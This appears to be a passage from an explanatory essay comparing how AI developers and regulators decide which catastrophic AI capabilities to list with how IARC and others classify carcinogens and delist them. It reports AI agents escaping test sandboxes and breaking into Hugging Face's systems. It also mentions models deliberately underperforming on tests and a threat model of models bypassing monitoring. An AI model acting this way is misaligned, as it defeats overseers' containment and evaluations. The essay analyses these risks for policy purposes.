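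Every list includes chemical and biological weapons. The EU's and Google's lists also include harmful manipulation, but California's definition omits it. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and names harmful manipulation only in the document it wrote to comply with the law. The lists also divide the risks from autonomous AI differently, so entries with similar names may cover different things.

### How the severity floor decides membership

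A *severity floor* is the minimum harm that a risk must be able to cause to qualify for a list. OpenAI has two. The Preparedness Framework refers to "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, while the Frontier Governance Framework uses 50 people and $1 billion. If the first two phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's floor is at least 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. The lower figures follow California's closely, except that OpenAI counts only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI also presents the lower figures as examples of severe harm, so a risk that fits neither could still qualify.

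The NotPetya attack of 2017 falls between the two floors. Russian military hackers released the malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies worldwide. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times California's damage figure but no more than a twentieth of what the Preparedness Framework requires. If attacks of this size were the worst that AI could enable, cybersecurity would not qualify for OpenAI's main list.

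Cybersecurity qualifies because OpenAI applies the floor to the worst plausible scenario in an area, which here includes attacks on military or industrial systems. Membership therefore depends partly on how broadly someone defines the entry. "Writing phishing emails" probably wouldn't qualify on its own, even though larger attacks often begin with phishing. Someone could get a capability listed by defining it broadly, or keep it off the list by splitting it into narrower capabilities that each fall below the floor.

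Floors also differ in which harms a list-maker can add together. Suppose that AI-written scams take $150 each from ten million people. The total of $1.5 billion is above California's figure, but the scams probably don't count as a single incident, which California requires. The total is also far below the floor in the Preparedness Framework. The EU Code has no fixed sum and gives weight to a model's reach, so an assessor could at least argue that the scams count under it.

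OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable if evaluators are scarce, but nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented event precisely. If the plausible harm from a risk ranges from $20 billion to $2 trillion, whether it meets a $200 billion floor for listing depends on which end of the range the assessor finds more convincing. Google's lower tier makes a wrong estimate less serious, because a risk judged to fall just short of "severe" can still trigger some duties.

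### Plausibility and measurability

OpenAI's first criterion is easy to meet because it requires a causal pathway to severe harm but no estimate of the pathway's probability. A sufficiently inventive analyst could find such a pathway for almost any capability. However, analysts can apply the criterion only to dangers that someone has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies they studied between 0% and 10% for their processes for identifying new kinds of risk. They also found that no company publishes probability or severity scores for its scenarios, which makes it hard for outsiders to check why one scenario led to an entry and another did not.

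Capabilities have to be "measurable" so that people can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Otherwise, the threshold either triggers nothing or triggers safeguards whenever somebody feels uneasy. But a capability can be dangerous even if nobody has a good test for it. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously. One of its reasons is that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency". That is a reason to do better studies, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

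OpenAI responds to uncertainty about a capability in opposite ways depending on whether the capability is already listed. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it imposed stricter controls. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases "even in the absence of direct evidence". But if a capability isn't yet listed, the lack of a good measurement counts against listing it. If two capabilities were equally likely to be dangerous, the same uncertainty would delay a release for the listed one and lead only to further research for the unlisted one.

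The criterion also gives developers, who decide how much to spend on measurement, an incentive to spend less. A company that never builds a test for a capability can truthfully say that it has no way to measure that capability. OpenAI tries to address this with the watch list, where it promises to work on better measurements but sets no deadline.

A weaker version of the criterion might be enough. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but cannot establish that it has. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot a simple laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that can may still fail at other steps. Tests like this could clear weak models with little effort and leave the more demanding investigations for stronger ones. They would work for some capabilities that nobody can yet measure precisely,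 but only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

A measurement can also meet the criterion but come too late to serve as a warning. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement is Critical when a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace is sustainable for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman AI research scientist. Google sets its threshold for accelerating AI research at the point where AI has already been used to speed up progress substantially. Both speedups are measurable, but they are already under way by the time the measurement is clear.

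### The 2021 baseline

Whether a harm is *net new* depends on what it is compared with, and a baseline from a fixed date keeps testers from missing risk that builds up gradually. Suppose a novice without AI has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon, and each new model raises the chance by 2 percentage points. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, they find a 2-point rise each time, and no model looks dangerous. Comparing the tenth model with the original baseline shows that the chance has risen from 1% to 21%.

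OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example in the criterion, but builds the date into its High threshold for biology and chemistry. That threshold depends on how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This comparison gets harder to make every year. Other technology improves too, so if ordering DNA becomes cheaper and easier, some of what a novice can do in 2031 but couldn't in 2021 won't be due to AI. Testers also have trouble recreating the conditions of 2021, because a control group that searches the web today will find AI-written pages and AI-generated answers.

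Google compares its models with a baseline "without generative AI" and gives no date. This avoids attributing to AI the added risk from cheaper DNA synthesis, but testers must estimate what people could do today if nobody had generative AI. California takes a similar approach to information. Its definition excludes a risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so developers can't discount a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot would give it too.

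Companies also consider their rivals when they decide on safeguards. Google says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Neither clause removes a capability from a list, but if several companies rely on such clauses in turn, protection against a listed capability could gradually weaken.

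Read literally, the "net new" test excludes little. It counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it "for that cost", and AI makes many kinds of work cheaper. A million individually written fraudulent letters would easily qualify. Most exclusions therefore have to come from the severity floor and the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

### Slow and cumulative harm

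OpenAI's fifth criterion would probably have kept tobacco off a list. Smoking kills far more people than any severity threshold requires, but the cancers usually appear decades after people start smoking, and many smokers can quit in the meantime. The harm is therefore neither immediate nor inevitable for lack of a feasible remedy. Addiction arguably makes quitting infeasible for many people, though, so the decision would depend on how strictly the list-maker reads "feasible". A remedy can also exist for decades before governments or individuals make much use of it.

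Financial losses can also build up slowly. A capability that caused $2 billion of damage a month would cause $200 billion in a little over eight years, although no single month would look like a catastrophe and each month's losses might be easy to stop.

There is still a good argument for the criterion. If a harm builds up slowly, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and correct it, so testing before release is less important. With a pathogen, it may be too late to correct the mistake. But the argument assumes that someone is watching, and developers' frameworks don't require them to measure capabilities they haven't listed.

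Other list-makers consider speed but don't make it a condition of entry. The EU Code treats speed and irreversibility as contributing characteristics. Google lists harmful manipulation even though it expects the harm to arrive more slowly, and gives this as a reason not to require very costly protection for the model's weights. It seems better to use speed to decide which safeguards are worth their cost than to decide what to list, because a slow harm can hurt as many people as a fast one.

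### Nuclear weapons and autonomy in 2025

OpenAI applied these criteria in April 2025 when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its main list to its watch list and split its Model Autonomy entry into three parts.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the nuclear change. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI added that legal controls prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

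OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria the entry failed, but it can hardly have been severity. The physical barriers suggest that the pathway is less plausible, and a list-maker can reasonably take them into account. The secrecy makes the risk harder to measure. If the barriers are what keep people safe, OpenAI should periodically check that they still hold. If its staff can't run the tests, it could ask a government laboratory with the necessary clearances to run them. OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials on how to assess these risks.

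The reasons also fit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a working bomb design. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and says it will prioritize nuclear risks because they are probably much more severe. A radiological attack might well fall below the severity floor, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument, and it moved the two capabilities together.

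OpenAI's other framework still lists all four CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but its higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. It names nuclear capability without setting a level at which safeguards become mandatory. Google's threshold applies to all four kinds of weapon.

OpenAI split its old autonomy entry and kept only AI self-improvement on the main list, as a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources) became Research Categories. OpenAI said that self-improvement poses a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and that it needs different evaluations. It considered the threat models for the other two too immature for the main list.

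Separating capabilities that need different tests makes sense, but OpenAI's explanation for self-improvement shows how flexible the criteria are. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict" consequences, even though the criteria require a risk to be measurable and severe. The harm is also indirect. OpenAI roughly defines the High level as giving every one of its researchers a capable engineering assistant, which would not itself kill anyone; the danger comes from whatever the faster research produces next.

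According to OpenAI, some capabilities on the watch list also pose an indirect risk because they could undermine the safeguards against listed capabilities. In its cybersecurity threat model, OpenAI warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's monitoring and compromise its ability to track every other risk. Criteria based on whether a single capability can cause a catastrophe tend to miss such combinations. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Google lists stealth and situational awareness directly, in its lower tier, and periodically assesses the misalignment risk from any model that reaches that level.

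The case for promoting long-range autonomy on OpenAI's list has become stronger since 2025. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic said its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. Axios reported growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when their safeguards are lowered. These incidents give OpenAI real cases from which to develop a threat model it once considered immature, though they don't show that a model could cause harm severe enough to meet OpenAI's floor.

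### How developers justify what they leave out

Developers rarely explain their exclusions in as much detail as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company documents its reasons for leaving a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% on it, the score the study gives a framework that barely acknowledges the matter.

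Scores for covering known risks were higher, with OpenAI first at 63% and Google DeepMind second at 43%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for inclusion, but find that neither explains why the excluded categories fail those criteria. This is slightly harsh on OpenAI, which did give reasons for moving nuclear capabilities but did not say which criteria those reasons refer to.

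The study covers only what companies put in their frameworks, so a company with careful internal records could score badly. It checks whether a commitment exists but doesn't assess its quality. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's place among the three best deserves some caution. Cohere scored no more than 10% even though it openly rejects certain risks and says why. Another assessor might have given it more credit for candour, however weak the reasons.

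## Grading the evidence for an entry

Developers who keep a capability off a list often call the evidence for it immature, but rarely say what evidence would change their minds. IARC does say this for carcinogens. Its working groups grade each kind of evidence separately and then look up the combination in a published table, so outsiders can see which finding decided a classification and what kind of new finding would change it.

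An *evidence stream* is a kind of evidence that reviewers grade separately. IARC has three: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about how an agent acts on cells and tissues.

### How IARC combines its three streams

Three of IARC's four grades for evidence from human studies are *sufficient*, *limited* and *inadequate*. The evidence is *sufficient* if cancer is more common among exposed people and the working group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something else explains the link, such as heavier smoking among the farmers who sprayed a pesticide. The evidence is *limited* if a causal link is credible but the group cannot rule out one or more of those three explanations. It is *inadequate* if the studies are missing, poor or inconsistent.

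The fourth grade, *evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity*, requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no increase in cancer, with narrow margins of error. Cancer can take more than 20 years to develop, so observing people for much less than about 30 years after exposure cannot count towards this grade.

Animal studies receive the same four grades. Tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species, normally count as sufficient evidence, while a single experiment usually counts as limited. Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate, and strong evidence normally requires consistent results from several experimental systems. The group also records whether those results come from exposed people, human cells, or only other systems such as rodents.

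These are the main routes to each group:

| Classification | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|
| Group 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient human evidence; or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| Group 2A, probably carcinogenic | Limited human evidence plus either sufficient animal evidence or strong mechanistic evidence; or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in human cells; or strong evidence that the agent acts like a class of agents with members in Group 1 or 2A |
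| Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Only one of these: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence |
| Group 3, not classifiable | Any other combination |

A working group can depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why. Group 3 is the largest group, with 498 agents in IARC's database, nearly half of all those classified. Agents are often in Group 3 because nobody has done the necessary research, so being in the group does not mean that an agent is safe. If good studies suggest that an agent is safe, the working group may add that it is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity. This partly answers the chemical industry's complaint about the loss of Group 4, although the agent stays in Group 3.

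### How one finding moves an agent

An invented industrial solvent shows how the table works. Each row adds one finding to those above it.

| New finding | Human | Animal | Mechanistic | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats get tumours in one experiment | Inadequate | Limited | Inadequate | 3 |
| A second laboratory finds tumours in mice | Inadequate | Sufficient | Inadequate | 2B |
| Several laboratories find that the solvent damages DNA in human cells | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | 2A |
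| Researchers consistently find the same damage in exposed workers | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |

The solvent reaches Group 1 although nobody has linked it to any human cancer. If the mouse study had instead been followed by a credible but inconclusive rise in cancer among workers, that would have been enough for Group 2A. Strong evidence that the mouse tumours arise through a process that does not occur in people would have returned the solvent to Group 3.

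Something similar happened with PFOA, an industrial chemical that persists in the environment and in people's bodies. IARC had placed it in Group 2B by 2016, according to *Application of the Key Characteristics of Carcinogens to Per and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*. It is now in Group 1, although IARC still grades the human cancer evidence as limited (*PFAS Toxicity*). Smith (2025), in *The key characteristics concept*, reports that two mechanistic findings contributed to the change: PFOA suppresses the immune system and alters the chemical marks that control which genes are active.

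Studies of people remain central even when they don't measure cancer. IARC (2026) counts 24 agents that have entered Group 1 since a general review in 2008–2009. For most of them, key evidence came from studies of people exposed at work or in the environment. Some of these studies measured cancer, and others measured earlier biological changes.

### Certainty is not potency

"Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning in IARC's scheme, and a weak carcinogen with excellent evidence ranks above a potent one with poor evidence.

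In November 2025, for example, IARC placed the herbicide atrazine in Group 2A. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (Cattley, De Roos and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of a type of lymphoma in which a piece of chromosome 14 has moved to chromosome 18. In the two studies combined, people exposed to atrazine had 2.03 times the odds of getting this lymphoma (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 3.68). Each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily is associated with only an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer, but processed meat is in Group 1 because the evidence that it causes cancer is much firmer.

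The working group called the atrazine evidence limited because there were only two studies with imprecise results, so it could not rule out chance. It did rule out bias with reasonable confidence. Patients often misremember which pesticides they used, and sick people may search their memories harder than healthy ones. But these patients didn't know whether their cancer cells carried the chromosome change, so faulty memory could hardly explain why the association appeared only in those whose cells did.

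IARC (2025) reviewed two other pesticides at the same meeting, and a comparison of all three shows how much the human evidence mattered:

| Pesticide | Human | Animal | Mechanistic | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2A |
| Alachlor | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2A |
| Vinclozolin | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | 2B |

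If someone discredited the two lymphoma studies, atrazine would fall to Group 2B. Alachlor's classification depends on one large study of American pesticide applicators, which linked it to cancer of the larynx. The cancer was more common among people with more exposure, even after the researchers adjusted for smoking, alcohol and other pesticides. The working group still did not call this evidence sufficient, partly because nobody had predicted a link with that cancer, and researchers who examine dozens of cancers will find some links by chance.

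### When the mechanism does not operate in people

Atrazine had been in Group 3 since 1998. That year's working group accepted that it caused cancer in animals, which would normally have put it in Group 2B. But the mammary tumours appeared only in the females of one strain of rat, and not if researchers had removed their ovaries. Atrazine seemed to speed up reproductive ageing in these rats, exposing them to high oestrogen for long periods. Reproductive ageing lowers oestrogen in women, so the group concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans. It also moved saccharin down from Group 2B on similar reasoning.

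By 2025 there were new human studies, new mechanistic evidence and a finding of uterine tumours in a different strain of rat, and atrazine moved up two groups at once. The 1998 working group may have been right about the mammary tumours, since an agent can cause cancer in more than one way. But showing that one mechanism does not operate in humans is little evidence about the others. Health Policy Watch's *US EPA dismisses WHO cancer agency determination that widely used herbicide is probably carcinogenic* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the new classification, so publishing a grading method does not guarantee agreement about the grades.

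IARC's current rules allow this kind of downgrade only if there is strong evidence that a mechanism does not operate in humans, and that evidence must concern the particular tumours that made the animal evidence sufficient. If enough other tumours remain to support the grade, the animal evidence keeps it.

### The key characteristics of carcinogens

A well-studied chemical may have thousands of papers on its biological effects, and reviewers with a favourite theory can easily find some that support it. To make the search more systematic, experts convened by IARC in 2012 looked for properties that known human carcinogens share. They settled on ten *key characteristics*, which include damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation, suppressing the immune system and letting cells divide indefinitely. Reviewers look for evidence of each property and grade how strong it is.

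*Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms* set out the approach in 2016 and tried it on benzene and on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. It found relevant positive studies for eight of the ten characteristics for benzene and seven for PCBs. IARC then used the method for 73 agents between 2015 and 2022. According to *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making*, working groups had mainly used mechanistic evidence to adjust a classification already derived from human and animal studies. Since 2019 they have considered it alongside those studies from the start.

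Critics say that the characteristics are not specific to carcinogens. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022), in *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, point out that many of the same processes occur in diseases other than cancer. If a chemical had to show all ten characteristics, hardly any would qualify, but if one were enough, far too many would. They add that nobody has proposed a defensible number in between. (One of the ten works for Syngenta, which sells atrazine.)

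A hypothetical example shows why specificity matters. Suppose 10% of the chemicals under review cause cancer, and 90% of those show a certain characteristic. If 45% of the harmless chemicals also show it, finding it raises the chance that a chemical is a carcinogen from 10% to only 18%. If just 5% of the harmless chemicals show it, the chance rises to 67%. To know which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to look for the characteristics as thoroughly in harmless chemicals as in suspected carcinogens.

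Smith, who helped to develop the approach, replies that the characteristics were never a checklist and that reviewers must combine them with human and animal evidence to establish that something is a carcinogen. This is a good answer for Groups 1 and 2A, where the characteristics count only together with another stream of evidence, but a weaker one for Group 2B, where strong evidence of key characteristics is enough by itself. IARC does tell its reviewers to be careful with one characteristic, oxidative stress, because harmless substances can cause it too.

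Doe and colleagues would replace IARC's groups with three categories that combine potency with the way a chemical causes cancer. A chemical that directly causes mutations at less than 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, such as the mould toxin aflatoxin, would go in the strictest category. One that causes cancer only by first damaging tissue, at doses over 100 milligrams per kilogram a day, would go in the mildest. These categories would give users more information than IARC's groups do, but assigning a chemical to one requires good data on both dose and mechanism.

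### American and European categories

The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens Process & Listing Criteria* defines two categories for the US Report on Carcinogens. A substance is "known" to be a human carcinogen if the evidence from human studies is sufficient, and "reasonably anticipated" to be one if the human evidence is limited or the animal evidence is sufficient. A substance can also qualify for the second category if it belongs to a well-defined chemical class with listed members, or if convincing evidence about its mechanism indicates that it would probably cause cancer in people. Compelling evidence that a mechanism does not operate in humans can keep a substance off the list. The *15th Report on Carcinogens* (2021) has 256 listings across both categories.

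In the EU's CLP regulation, category 1A (known carcinogens) depends largely on human evidence and category 1B (presumed carcinogens) largely on animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is not convincing enough for 1A or 1B. Experts also weigh factors such as tumour type and how the tumour arose, so the EU column below gives only the usual outcome.

| Evidence | IARC | United States | EU |
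|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient in humans | Group 1 | Known | 1A |
| Limited in humans, sufficient in animals | Group 2A | Reasonably anticipated | 1B |
| Inadequate in humans, sufficient in animals | Group 2B | Reasonably anticipated | 1B |
| Limited in humans, little else | Group 2B | Reasonably anticipated | 2 |

An agent with good animal evidence and no human evidence gets the lowest of IARC's three carcinogen groups, but it can get an EU category in which most pesticides are barred. The two bodies may agree about the studies and differ only in how much evidence they require for a stronger label. AI list-makers who borrow a label such as "probable" would therefore have to borrow its definition too. They need only as many grades as they have different responses, since adding a grade that doesn't change anyone's duties will mostly cause arguments.

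### Four evidence streams for AI capabilities

A similar system for AI would grade the evidence that a capability can lead to the severe harm described in an entry. This is a claim about hazard, so the grade would not depend on a developer's current safeguards. The evidence could come from incidents in the world, controlled trials with human participants, capability tests on models, and causal threat models.

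#### Incidents

Incidents are the nearest counterpart to studies of human cancer. A well-investigated incident can establish that a model contributed to real harm under conditions no tester designed. Confounding is still a problem, because the attacker might have succeeded without AI. The sample is also biased, because victims hide some breaches and others go undetected. A rise in reported incidents may only mean that monitoring has improved.

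For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks in the summer of 2026. In one of these escapes, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This incident is very good evidence that an AI model can break into a real company, because the agents carried out the intrusion themselves, which leaves little room for confounding.

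It is much weaker evidence of a catastrophe. The damage was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's severity floor, and it affected a company that hosts AI models, not a power grid. The count of three escapes also comes without the number of test runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. Three escapes in 30 runs would be a rate of 10%, while three in 300,000 would be one in 100,000. And because OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for these tests, the escapes are better evidence of the hazard than of the risk from released products.

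#### Controlled trials

Researchers can test how an AI model affects what people can do, whereas they can't ethically give people a suspected carcinogen to see whether they get cancer. They can give volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If the difference between the groups is large enough, researchers can attribute it to the model. Experiments on AI persuasion also belong to this stream.

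Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

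The results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and in growing cells it succeeded 68.8% of the time, against 55.3% for the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

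The trial was too small for its main result to be reassuring. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. IARC's grade for evidence of safety requires several studies with narrow margins of error, but this single trial's interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase. By IARC's definitions, "inadequate" would be a fair grade for this trial on its own, though it does make a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models less likely.

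Trials have other limits. Volunteers on a schedule may give up sooner than a determined attacker, and results for novices do not apply to trained biologists. A trial can also take so long to organise, run and publish that developers have already replaced the models it tested.

#### Capability tests

Capability tests serve roughly the same role as animal studies. Developers can run them on every model before release and repeat them cheaply. A test can show that a model can perform a certain step, such as finding a flaw in a program or correcting a laboratory protocol, but not that a person would manage to use the help. A model may also score poorly because the testers prompted it badly or because it underperformed on purpose, even if it has the capability.

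A test is stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the harm. When Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox in a test, it did what a real attacker would do. Biology tests usually consist of questions and plans, and someone still has to do the lab work by hand. Hong and colleagues ran their trial because models already did very well on biology tests, but nobody knew whether that ability would help novices in the lab.

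People grading evidence about AI capabilities would therefore need an equivalent of IARC's rule about mechanisms that do not operate in humans. They could discount a test result if they had strong evidence that success on the test does not carry over to the real task, for example because the answers had leaked into the training data. Atrazine's history is a reason to apply such a rule narrowly. Leaked answers invalidate one test, but they don't show that the model lacks the capability.

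#### Threat models

A causal threat model sets out the steps from a model's help to the final harm, much as mechanistic evidence traces the steps from a chemical to a tumour. It can show which steps matter most. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and an unaided novice has a 90% chance of completing the first, 50% the second and 2% the third. The overall chance of success is 0.9%. Perfect help with the first step would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while help that raised the chance of completing the last step to 20% would raise it to 9%. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort on the last step.

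A threat model is an argument, so it cannot show that any of its steps works as described. Strong mechanistic evidence at IARC consists of experimental results, so a threat model deserves comparable weight only if someone has tested its main steps.

List-makers would also struggle to produce a counterpart to the key characteristics. IARC's experts derived theirs from a large number of proven human carcinogens, but there are no proven AI catastrophes to work from. The obvious candidates for key characteristics, such as autonomy or wide reach, are just as common in harmless uses. Such properties could help evaluators decide where to look, but they shouldn't raise a grade by themselves.

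#### Combining the four

The streams could combine in a table like IARC's:

| Grade | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Established | Incidents that caused the severe harm, with other explanations ruled out; or strong evidence from trials or smaller incidents, plus strong capability tests and a threat model with every main link tested |
| Probable | At least limited evidence from trials or incidents, plus strong capability tests |
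| Possible | Either strong capability tests or at least limited evidence from trials or incidents, but not both |
| Not classifiable | A threat model with untested links, or less |

Severe harm from cyberattacks would be graded at least "probable" on the evidence above, because Astra's test results were strong and a smaller incident has occurred. Help for novices with biological weapons would be graded only "possible" if the trial by Hong and colleagues and the models' biology scores were the only evidence. That lower grade would not make biology the lesser danger, because these grades, like IARC's groups, rank certainty, and a possible pandemic may deserve more precautions than a probable theft.

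### Evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened

IARC's top grade for evidence in humans almost always requires more than one study. A similar standard for engineered pandemics, applied literally, would delay listing until a second pandemic had occurred. A rule that required data on the final harm would therefore list every capability too late, and it would fail most badly for the risks that matter most.

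The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate, one year without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about three a year, with 95% confidence, and ten years would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year. Ruling out a rate of one per hundred years would take about 300 years, and by then the models would be very different from today's.

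Carcinogen reviewers have faced a milder version of this problem, because waiting for human evidence means waiting for people to get cancer. For some agents, researchers showed the danger in animals before anyone found it in humans. IARC, the US and the EU can therefore place a substance in one of their categories on animal evidence alone. IARC can put a substance in Group 1 without sufficient human cancer data, but only if researchers have found strong signs of the mechanism in exposed people.

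AI list-makers can use the same compromise and look for events that would have to precede the catastrophe. They can test whether novices can grow cells or whether a model can break into a company's systems, without waiting for an engineered pandemic or a ruined power grid. These intermediate outcomes are common enough to study and mild enough to survive. The steps between them and the final harm remain uncertain, and a tested threat model is most useful for studying those steps.

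Accepting indirect evidence, such as capability tests with every safeguard removed, could produce too many alarms, much as high-dose tests in rodents did. Requiring trials or incidents for the "probable" grade gives some protection against this, and gives developers who doubt an alarm a good reason to pay for a larger trial.

Unlike a chemical's properties, AI capabilities can also improve after evidence about them is collected. A finding that one model can do something dangerous will usually hold for its more capable successors, but a finding that it can't may be out of date within months. Each negative result should therefore name the models it covers, and graders should stop relying on it once developers release substantially stronger ones. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, for instance, provides little evidence about whether Astra could help a novice.

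## Removing an entry

Even for chemicals, whose properties stay the same, list-makers remove entries rarely and slowly, and for several quite different reasons.

*Delisting* is the formal removal of an entry. The National Toxicology Program (NTP) prepares the US Report on Carcinogens. The report first appeared in 1980 but had no formal delisting procedure until a reform in 1996. According to NTP's *History of the Report on Carcinogens*, the health secretary approved broader criteria that year, which let reviewers consider how a substance causes tumours as well as whether it does. The reform also created a way to petition for removal. NTP (1999) asked petitioners for a rationale and supporting data, such as journal articles or surveys of exposure.

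### Saccharin

The artificial sweetener saccharin was an early test of the new procedure. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats, the US Food and Drug Administration tried to ban it. Congress kept it on sale with a warning label, and in 1981 the Report listed it as reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen. The federal institute that houses NTP reported that the rats with more bladder cancer had eaten diets containing 5 to 7.5% saccharin (NIEHS, 1997).

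The Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 rule *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* describes a study in which a diet of 1% saccharin had no effect on rats. The rats' dose was about 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A 70-kilogram adult would have to eat 35 grams a day to match even that harmless dose. Saccharin is about 300 times as sweet as sugar, so 35 grams would be as sweet as more than 10 kilograms of sugar.

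In 1996 the Calorie Control Council, an industry group, asked NTP to remove saccharin from its list of carcinogens. Two government review committees favoured removal, but in a 1997 advisory vote NTP's board of scientific counselors backed keeping the entry by 4 to 3, as Oncology NEWS International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen* reported.

The main argument for removal was about how the tumours arose. In rats, high doses of sodium saccharin cause solid particles containing calcium phosphate to form in the urine. These injure the lining of the bladder, and the rapid cell growth that repairs the damage leads to tumours. An IARC working group concluded that this does not happen in people, because human urine has a different composition, and IARC published the decision to move saccharin to Group 3 in 1999. The group still graded the evidence that sodium saccharin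 causes cancer in animals as sufficient, but it did not accept that the rat tumours indicated a danger to people.

NTP delisted saccharin in 2000 for much the same reason, though it acknowledged gaps in the evidence. The mouse studies were inconsistent, and most of the human studies had looked at artificial sweeteners in general. NTP wrote that it was "impossible to absolutely conclude" that saccharin posed no threat, but that it did not anticipate cancer "under conditions of general usage". The evidence no longer met the criteria for listing, and NTP did not also require proof that saccharin was safe.

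In the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the delisting "a serious mistake". The group said it could take as long as 40 years to find out whether saccharin causes cancer in humans. It was partly right, because someone who started drinking diet soda as a child in 1977 had been doing so for only 23 years by 2000, and IARC wants about 30 years of observation before it counts a human study as evidence of safety. But saccharin had been on sale since 1900, so some people had used it for much longer than 40 years. Waiting for studies of those who started as children would also have kept saccharin on the list whatever scientists learned about the rats.

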